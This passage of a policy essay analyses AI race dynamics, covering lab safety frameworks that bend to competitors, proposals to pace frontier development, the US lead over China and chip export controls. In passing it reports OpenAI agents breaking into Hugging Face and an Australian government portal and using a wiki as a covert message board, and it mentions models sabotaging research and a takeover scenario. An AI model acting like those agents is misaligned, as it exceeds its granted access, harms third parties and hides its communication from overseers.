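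Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) later tested some of these ideas on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which 338 participants raced in pairs. In every round, each player chose a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also earned more immediately. Unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one in five chance of ending each round.

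The researchers had expected people to take more care when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either, but their opponent's previous move did. If the opponent had just made an unsafe move, the odds that a player would do the same nearly doubled.

Players also tended to be less safe when they were behind, although that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the findings need to be tested again. Setbacks in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm both sides. Still, the experiment suggests that a government or company may respond more to what its rival does than to the size of the danger, which would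 make a race to the bottom easier to start.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI has written this logic into its own policy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation.

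The *Financial Times* reported in the same month that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some safety testers from months to days, under pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said it relies more on automated tests because it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Automated tests can cover more than people can in the same time, so faster testing is not always worse. But a tester with a few days will struggle to find a danger that no automated test covers.

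Anthropic changed its policy more openly. Its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them acceptably safe, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant update yet.

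Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of its promises depend on its competitors. If it has a model that could automate most AI research or greatly speed it up, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make the model safe. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk of catastrophe, it will match them or wait until it can.

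These promises make sense in a stag hunt, where a player should be careful if the others are. But it is hard to tell whether they are, because companies hide their best models from each other, and Anthropic admits that it will often not know which situation it is in. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that is much weaker than the commitment it gave up.

The policies show that both companies expect competition to affect safety, but not how much safety either has given up. A change that looks like a concession to rivals may also have another cause. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if the report is right, companies also reorganise for reasons unrelated to competition.

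Governments show similar signs of competitive pressure. In 2025 the US House passed a moratorium on state AI laws, and Britain has delayed its bill on frontier models. The British delay looks more like competition for American investment and goodwill than a response to China.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped that competition could also improve safety, because a company that adopted strong safeguards and still did well commercially would put pressure on the others to follow. Amodei describes this as getting AI companies to compete on safety.

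When it rewrote its policy, Anthropic (2026) reviewed how well the idea had worked. It said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that some companies had also copied its use of classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with biological weapons. California, New York and the EU had since required such frameworks by law. Anthropic may be taking too much credit, since the British government also asked companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. But the companies did converge on more safety measures, which would be surprising in a simple race to the bottom.

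Other parts of the plan failed. Anthropic had hoped that companies and governments would be persuaded to act together when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A slower laboratory study also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

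The safeguards that spread were ones a company could adopt alone without falling behind. Anthropic says it introduced its own at reasonable cost, and a published framework also reassures customers and legislators. The commitment it dropped would have slowed it down in the race. Similarly, under its current policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's much better safeguard if it could do so for the same effort or less, but not necessarily to delay a model.

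Some companies have nevertheless given up more for safety. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general sale. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might be critically dangerous at hacking. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the new safeguards were guiding the pace of its development. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of compute. If ten times the compute is worth one to two years of progress, a developer that needed a fifth more compute for all its training would fall behind by one to two months.

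OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that this undercuts the industry's usual claim that it cannot leave the race.

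OpenAI's restraint is evidence against that claim, but it came after an accident. The attack on Hugging Face gave the company new reasons to fear another attack, including lawsuits and new laws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks after the August announcement, rated Astra as the company's first model with critical hacking abilities and described the stronger safeguards that the rating required. Companies apparently can slow down when the danger is visible and they are likely to be blamed. A race to the bottom is more likely over dangers that nobody has seen yet.

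Askell and colleagues point out that drug companies also gain by being first to market, yet don't usually race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe companies pay for the harm they do. These pressures are weaker in AI, where buyers can't easily judge a model's safety and the worst accidents could cost more than any company could pay.

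### China or the company across town

If American developers are cutting safety because of competition with each other, an American law can address the problem, but it cannot do much if the cause is mainly competition with China.

Most of the evidence suggests that the leading American AI companies are racing mainly against each other, not China. OpenAI's clause refers to any other frontier developer, and Anthropic's policy refers to competitors without naming a country. Amodei blames commercial incentives for the race to the bottom. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows its rivals' strength chooses its safety level according to its lead over the nearest one. Anthropic's nearest rival in November 2026 was OpenAI, so a week's delay by Anthropic would probably have helped OpenAI more than any company in China.

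Chinese companies add some pressure. OpenAI published its clause three months after DeepSeek came close to the best American models. A Chinese developer could also trigger the clause by releasing a capable open-weight model. This pressure will grow as the gap between Chinese and American models narrows.

American companies can't easily solve the domestic part of the problem on their own. Competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need government support. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. A law that held every American developer to the same tests would remove much of the problem, since none of them could gain on the others by skipping a test. The country would lose some time against China, but probably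 only days or weeks if the law required testing and did not halt training.

Fear of China matters more in politics than inside the companies. American politicians give it as one of their main reasons for not passing a law requiring AI companies to test their models, even though the law would deal mostly with competition between American companies. Competition between countries is harder to regulate. Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a state but is difficult to impose beyond its borders. An American law could assure Anthropic that OpenAI is testing its models, but not that DeepSeek is.

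## Whether the United States could slow down and stay ahead

A law that made every American developer run the same tests would probably set the country back only days or weeks against China. Some of the people who build frontier models now want rules intended to slow development, which could set it back months. Such rules are the hardest case for the claim that the United States can regulate AI and keep its lead. If the country can stay ahead under them, it can certainly do so while requiring audits and incident reports.

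### From an open letter to a delayed training run

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

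The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the government to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one. Fortune (2026) found their wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that they had taken the mood in Washington into account. The administration had spent two months restricting new models with few published rules. It had barred two Anthropic models and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

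On 12 September, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or hack computers, and studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers could use the extra time to find out why.

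His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He said a coordinated slowdown would not have to sacrifice the American lead.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft joined Altman and Musk in supporting Amodei within hours, while Jensen Huang disagreed, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Trump dismissed the idea. Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that companies should be responsible for what they create but that staying ahead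 of China was important, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). The White House did accept part of the first step. Its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators, Amodei says.

Amodei published Part 2 of his essay on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and it has paused the general release of new frontier models until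 its filters against misuse improve. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day the essay was published, so investors seem not to have expected the delay to do much damage.

Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. He describes it as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He also wants the government to be able to block a training run if a model's safeguards lag behind its capabilities. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) calls this power close to a licence to train, and the most far-reaching idea in Amodei's essay. Hours after that essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own, which called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes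 relative to people but gave the government no role in enforcing them.

### Four ways to slow down

About a week after the July letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for an American slowdown. The signatories had said that the world lacked the tools for pacing. The forecasters at AI Futures think the government could start with almost no preparation, though preparing would make a slowdown cheaper and more effective. Their options are:

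- The government orders a temporary pause on making models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. One simple way is to make companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers.
- Companies spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable.
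- Companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Independent assessors estimate the risk that each company will cause a catastrophe, and the company has to stay below a limit.

AI Futures sees the pause as a stopgap. Companies could still stockpile data for later training, and their human researchers would keep finding more efficient methods.

The second option requires publication because most AI research improves both safety and capability, and a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A company that has to publish its code and results pays for work that also benefits its competitors, so it has little reason to pass off capability research as safety research. Chinese developers could read the results too, so AI Futures would let companies keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's design.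 It would also start the safety share at about 5 per cent while auditors learned what leaked.

The nine-month rule would have its largest effect late, when AI does most of the research and an old model is a poor substitute for a new one. Fixed shares of compute would slow development mostly earlier, when AI is less capable and AI Futures thinks a slowdown is worth less. The nine-month rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research on its successor. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have less reason to object to the rule, because if they are right, it will hardly slow anyone down.

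AI Futures illustrates the last option with an example in which AI, at full speed, would take 18 months to get from fully automated programming to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance of taking over irreversibly. A limit on risk might reduce that chance to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, each would be allowed a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month, provided the transition still took about 18 months. If it took 30, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60 per cent. For comparison, American regulators limit the chance of a catastrophic failure in an aircraft to one in a billion per hour of flight.

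In principle, AI Futures considered this the best of the four. But it now disagrees with Amodei, who would rather block models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards than limit the compute that companies spend on research. According to Parekh, he thinks thresholds reward companies for making models safer and not just for going slowly. A limit on compute is cruder, but auditors can measure it, and a government could not easily use it to punish one company it disliked. Anthropic has some reason to worry about that, because it had to suspend two of its models in June after an improvised use of export law.

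### How much time the measures buy

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the delay had set back everything Anthropic does, it would have used up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

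The effect is probably far smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop research, so its staff can keep improving the methods its next model will use.

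The waiting periods cause more delay, because a company has to wait again after each new model. Lifland estimates the delay to two milestones, the full automation of AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
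| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In both rows, the wait is assumed to apply the whole time AI is speeding up its own development. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The figures are medians of very wide distributions, from forecasters who expect AI to accelerate quickly. If it accelerates more slowly, the waits will cause less delay and matter less.

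### Why China would slow down too

If the United States slowed down, China would probably slow down too, although opponents of a slowdown often assume it would not. Chinese developers distill American models and use American methods that leak or that spies steal, so they would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly. AI Futures estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped altogether. This implies that Chinese progress would fall to between one-third and two-thirds of its present speed.

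The same reasoning covers a partial slowdown. Let *L* be the lead in months, *f* the share of Chinese progress that depends on American work, and *u* the speed of American development as a fraction of its normal speed. If both countries normally move equally fast, China's speed becomes 1 − *f* + *fu*. It then gains (1 − *f*)(1 − *u*) months of progress on the United States every month, so the lead lasts

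*L* / [(1 − *f*)(1 − *u*)] months.

With a lead of six months, China would draw level after:

| Chinese progress that depends on American work | US stops | US at half speed | US at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| A third | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

The extra time for safety work is the same in every column. A country that stops for 12 months gains 12 months. If it runs at half speed for 24 months, it makes 12 months' progress and again gains 12. Going slowly instead of stopping spreads the extra time over *L*/(1 − *f*) months, but the total gained is always *L*. AI Futures reaches a similar conclusion, that a slowdown by the United States alone can gain at most about a year.

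Nobody has measured *f* well. Chinese companies did postpone flagship models after American firms made distillation harder, but they were also losing access to foreign data centres, so the cause of the delays is unclear. An American slowdown would also take a while to affect China, because Chinese developers could go on learning from American models already on sale. Advocates of pacing also want to stop distillation and theft, which would lengthen the lead but make China less dependent on American work, so a later slowdown would hold it back less. The tradeoff could still be worthwhile because, as AI Futures points out, a slowdown that gave companies time to secure their models might end up lengthening the lead.

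AI Futures suggests that China might also choose to slow down because it wants safe AI too. But the first reactions in Chinese state media were not encouraging. Qi's article in the *Global Times* quotes Chinese experts who saw Amodei and his opponents in Washington as sharing the aim of containing China. Amodei wants tighter export controls along with a slowdown, so Chinese readers might not see the slowdown as a gesture of restraint.

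### Chips as the larger lead

Parrack, at Forethought, thinks the debate should focus on the United States' advantage in compute rather than its lead in research. A research lead of a few months is easy to lose, but the United States has about nine times China's compute, and a company that does less research keeps its chips. Under Parrack's version of pacing, companies cap the compute they use for research and continue to sell AI.

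He first argues that pacing might not slow development. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Its agents used a German software wiki as a message board and got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, among other places, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of suspicious activity. A steadier pace could have avoided some of this. It is less likely to have sped up the United States as a whole, because other American companies kept working while OpenAI dealt with its accidents.

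The argument from compute is stronger. On a scale where China's total compute is 1, America's is 9. If China spent half of its compute on research, the United States could match that with 0.5, less than 6 per cent of its own. It would have 8.5 left for everything else, 17 times China's remaining 0.5.

By this measure, the United States seems able to stay ahead even under AI Futures' second option. That option leaves 5 per cent of American compute for capability research, and AI Futures assumes that the published safety research would add the equivalent of another 5 per cent. Together these come to 0.9, nearly twice what China would be using. Parrack mentions a gentler option, in which the United States sets its research compute at twice China's, extends its lead and uses the rest for safety and security.

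He raises three objections to his own argument. One is that China could pool its compute while American companies could not. If five American companies each held a fifth of the country's compute, each would have 1.8 times as much as the whole of China. Without a cap, even a single national Chinese project would have less compute than any of them. But if research were limited to the equivalent of 10 per cent of each company's compute, each would have 0.18 times China's total for research, while the Chinese project could have 0.5 times that total or more. A slowdown that looks safe when one compares countries could therefore leave every American company behind. Pooling would take chips away from China's programme to spread AI through the economy, and Washington could respond by raising the cap or letting American companies work together.

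Parrack also asks what would happen if export controls failed during the slowdown. If the American advantage in total compute fell to two to one, the 10 per cent allowance would come to 0.2, and China's 0.5 would be two and a half times as much. Matching China would take a quarter of American compute. Buying chips and building data centres takes time, so the ratio would fall gradually and officials could loosen the cap as it changed. The slowdown could also weaken the American side of the ratio. Parekh notes that a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, and companies that expect slower progress may build fewer data centres.

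The third danger is that the United States loses its lead by accident. AI Futures answers that the country could speed up again if China were about to overtake it, but officials would have to notice in time. American testers mostly measure models that Chinese companies have released, and some of those companies have begun to withhold their strongest abilities. Restarting also takes time. If officials need two months to notice a Chinese advance and a new training run takes three, they have to order the restart five months before China would catch up, which shortens a 12-month halt to seven months. Companies that had kept training at a reduced rate could recover faster, which is a good reason to prefer a slower pace to a full stop.

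### Critics of the slowdown and of those who propose it

Some critics object to a slowdown regardless of the arithmetic. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, an UnHerd article, Leavy (2026) says a country can win the AI race either by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both, and notes that people downloaded China's open-weight Qwen models three billion times in six months.

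China built that advantage in open-weight models while American companies were moving as fast as they could, so a slowdown can't have caused it. American companies could also keep releasing smaller open-weight models during a slowdown. But Leavy is right that developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a law requiring them to be able to recall their most capable models would bar them from releasing those models openly. His point about superintelligence assumes that China is trying to build it first, though the public evidence for that is weak, and that whoever builds it first will be able to control it.

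Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, wants tougher regulation but doesn't want AI companies to design it. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them when they get in its way. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them, but evaluators would work at Anthropic by invitation. They would probably earn far less than the Anthropic employees beside them and might hope to be hired. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its losses.

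Amodei's second essay partly answers this, since he now asks for a law that lets the government stop companies' training runs, including Anthropic's. But Karpf's worry about revision remains, because Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to stop training unsafe models after deciding that its competitors would not do the same, and it could drop a 14-day wait for the same reason. A slowdown that depends on several companies' goodwill will probably last only until one of them falls behind. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, also expects that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

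### How long the United States could afford it

The United States can slow down alone and stay ahead if it starts with a lead of at least six months or so, if much of China's progress depends on American work, and if officials can see what Chinese laboratories are doing in time to respond. For a slowdown of more than a few months, the United States must also keep its advantage in chips. Under these conditions, a complete halt could last perhaps seven months, allowing five months to notice Chinese progress and restart. With the same allowance, the halt could last only about one month if China's progress did not depend on American work at all.

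Amodei's proposed waiting period fits within these limits. By Lifland's estimates, it would delay the later milestone by 3.5 to 5 months. If half of Chinese progress depends on American work, the United States would lose about two months of its lead by then. If none of it depends on American work, the United States would lose most of a six-month lead, which would be a serious loss. With the 14-day wait, it would lose a month at most.

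When a slowdown starts matters as much as how long it lasts, because a country can use up its lead only once. AI Futures is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. In August, some members thought starting immediately was clearly good, while others thought it neutral or only weakly good. A trial with a small safety share would use up little of the lead and would show whether auditors can do the job.

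The value of slowing down for a few months, or even a year, depends on how much safety work remains. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so a one-sided slowdown might provide the low end of that range. Lifland expects that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, longer than any plausible American lead. He would still pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and raced ahead, he would have American companies resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

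## What isolating China does to the lead and to safety

The United States could slow AI development for a long time without losing its lead over China only if it kept its advantage in chips. Export controls, the best-known part of isolation, are its main tool for keeping that advantage. The other parts have different aims, and far fewer laws implement them.

| Part of isolation | Aim | Position in late 2026 |
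|---|---|---|
| Chip and equipment controls | Limit the compute that Chinese developers can buy, rent or make | Tightened in November |
| Bans on access to American models | Keep the best models from Chinese companies and the army | Mostly the companies' own policy |
| Measures against distillation | Stop cheap copying of American models | Company defences, a White House memo and a House bill |
| Limits on research ties and visas | Stop knowledge from leaving with people | Erratic |
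| Exclusion from rule-making bodies | Reduce Chinese influence on standards | Partial |

OpenAI cut off developers in China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. The law adds little to these bans. In January 2025 Biden's officials created an export category for the parameters of advanced closed models, part of a worldwide licensing scheme called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration never enforced the scheme and deleted the category in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anthropic reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill on distillation. The company also wants Congress to state clearly that the practice is illegal and to help American developers share information about who is doing it.

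Policy on Chinese students and researchers has been less steady. When the two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, but in August Trump said 600,000 Chinese students could come. Restricting visas is the part of isolation most likely to shrink the American lead, because a ban would send home some of the many Chinese researchers who work in the United States, along with what they have learned.

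Western governments have also formed groups without China. Several founded a network of AI safety institutes in 2024. In mid-November 2026, the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration, part of an American initiative called Pax Silica, sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). So far the signatories have only promised to coordinate, and the declaration concerns the supply of chips and minerals more than the safety of models.

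### Chip policy up to November 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Trump has since both tightened and loosened the limits. In April 2025 his administration required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. Nvidia's chips then disappeared from the Chinese market for a time, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

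After a summit with Xi later that year, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip that can train advanced models. In January 2026 officials began reviewing export applications one by one, subject to security conditions, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

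In July a Commerce Department official described deliveries of the H200 as very limited. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the H200 family in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

The day before, the Commerce Department had also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad. Companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres, which the earlier rules did not clearly forbid. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide "significant" computing power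 to companies based in China. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an American company. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of chip speed. By Nvidia's published specifications, that is about 760 H200s, which is small compared with the around 100,000 chips used in the largest American training runs of 2025. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, so Chinese shopping and social media companies can keep renting chips for them.

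The rule also exposed a dispute in Washington. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department is responsible for export controls. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), also from Reuters, links the rule to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling.

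### Evidence that chip controls work

Chinese executives say that they are short of compute and blame export controls. One, at a large Chinese cloud company, called the effect of getting controlled American chips "huge, really huge", according to Anthropic. These executives have some reason to exaggerate, because they want Washington to sell them chips. Chinese officials and state media tend to call the controls futile, and they have some reason to understate the effect. The companies' actions are better evidence than any of these statements. They pay for smuggled chips and rent foreign ones, and when foreign computing became harder to get in late 2026, several postponed their flagship models.

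The best-known projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026 come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Astral Codex Ten reports three of its scenarios. The last column below restates each one as the number of units China adds for every 31 the United States adds.

| Forecast for 2026 | American additions relative to China's | China adds |
|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 to 1 | 1 |
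| Smuggling at the usual rate | 10 to 1 | 3.1 |
| Free sale of top chips | about 2 to 1 | about 15 |

In the second row, smuggled chips make up about two-thirds of the compute China adds. If that is right, better enforcement of existing rules could be worth more than most new ones. The think tank also modelled even larger exports, which would let China add more compute than the United States.

The year these forecasts covered is nearly over, and the free-sale scenario did not come true. China bought $2.4 billion of licensed chips in Nvidia's latest quarter, while Nvidia made $107.6 billion from data centres worldwide. It is harder to tell how much smuggling there was, but each country's total compute gives some indication. If the United States had ten times China's compute at the start of 2026 and doubled its own during the year, additions at 31 to one would have raised the ratio to about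 15, while additions at ten to one, as in the smuggling scenario, would have left it at ten. Parrack's estimate for 2026 is about nine, which fits the smuggling scenario much better, although his figure and the starting figure may count chips differently.

### Evidence that they leak or backfire

Some of the leaks are very large. Anthropic mentions that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales in its best-documented quarter. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had only about $50 million a year to police all this, according to Astral Codex Ten.

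Critics also say that controls push China to make its own chips. They probably do, since a company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another Chinese supplier. But China launched its national chip fund and its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan years before the controls, so it would have been trying to make its own chips anyway. Its factories still cannot get the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they struggle to make the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. The chip controls have not backfired more badly because the equipment controls keep Huawei from supplying most of the customers it gains from them. Astral Codex Ten expects China to need a decade or so to catch up in chips, so Chinese substitutes would become a serious problem in the 2030s.

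Another claim is that the chip shortage has made Chinese developers more efficient. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones when the chips are counted properly. Anthropic adds that finding efficient methods takes many experiments, and therefore compute. Both points are reasonable, but Chinese developers have stayed within four to eight months of the frontier with about a ninth of the compute, so something is making up for the shortage. Copying and smuggling explain part of it. It is unknown how much is due to ingenuity, which tighter controls would not remove.

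The lost revenue is smaller than lobbyists suggest. The $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. In 2025 Huang predicted that China would soon be a $50 billion market for AI chips, which would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's revenue at its present rate. The loss is smaller still while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell the same chips to other customers. Its total revenue doubled in a year when it sold very little to China.

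### Huang's case and the consistency test

Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned. The scandal that preceded his departure was linked to export controls because it involved a woman who worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that American officials have been investigating since 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into chip diversion, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Neither the scandal nor the resignation affects whether his argument for selling to China was right.

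He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Developers write their software for the Nvidia chips they use, and moving it to another company's chips is slow and expensive. If China's many AI developers build on American hardware, the rest of the world will probably keep doing so, and the sales will help pay for Nvidia's next designs. A ban gives Huawei a large market with no serious competitor. Once Huawei has learned to make good chips there, it can sell them everywhere else, and Nvidia may never win back the customers it has lost.

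Alexander questions the consistency of people who make this case while opposing safety rules because of China. He estimates that the rules under discussion would shorten the United States' lead by a few days, while free chip sales would shorten it by many months. He argues that anyone who opposes the rules because of the race should therefore oppose the sales far more strongly. His main example is Sacks, who has fought both safety rules and limits on chip exports.

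Sacks could defend chip sales to China by his own standard, which is that America wins if the world runs on its technology. But by that standard a short safety test hardly matters, which weakens his case against testing. He could still hold both positions if he showed that the market gained by selling chips is worth more than the months of lead lost. The White House has the same difficulty. In its 2025 Action Plan it asked for light rules and tighter export enforcement, which is consistent, but six months later it opened the way for H200 sales.

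Someone who fails the test may still be right about safety rules, but the race with China cannot be their whole reason. The test can also be awkward for people who want the United States to slow down. If they also want to sell chips to China, they are shortening the time that a slowdown could last.

Alexander rejects the usual counterargument that selling chips keeps China dependent. He considers it naive because China has spent decades buying foreign technology and then learning to make its own. The recent evidence mostly supports him. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, which a government content to depend on Nvidia would not have done. The cloud executive who called American chips important also dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

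Dependence would help Washington only if it could threaten to cut off supply. A chip that has been sold keeps working for years, and using the threat even once would give every Chinese buyer a reason to find another supplier. According to Anthropic, if Chinese companies can get American chips at home, Huawei can send more of its own abroad, so the sales might speed up the foreign competition that Huang fears.

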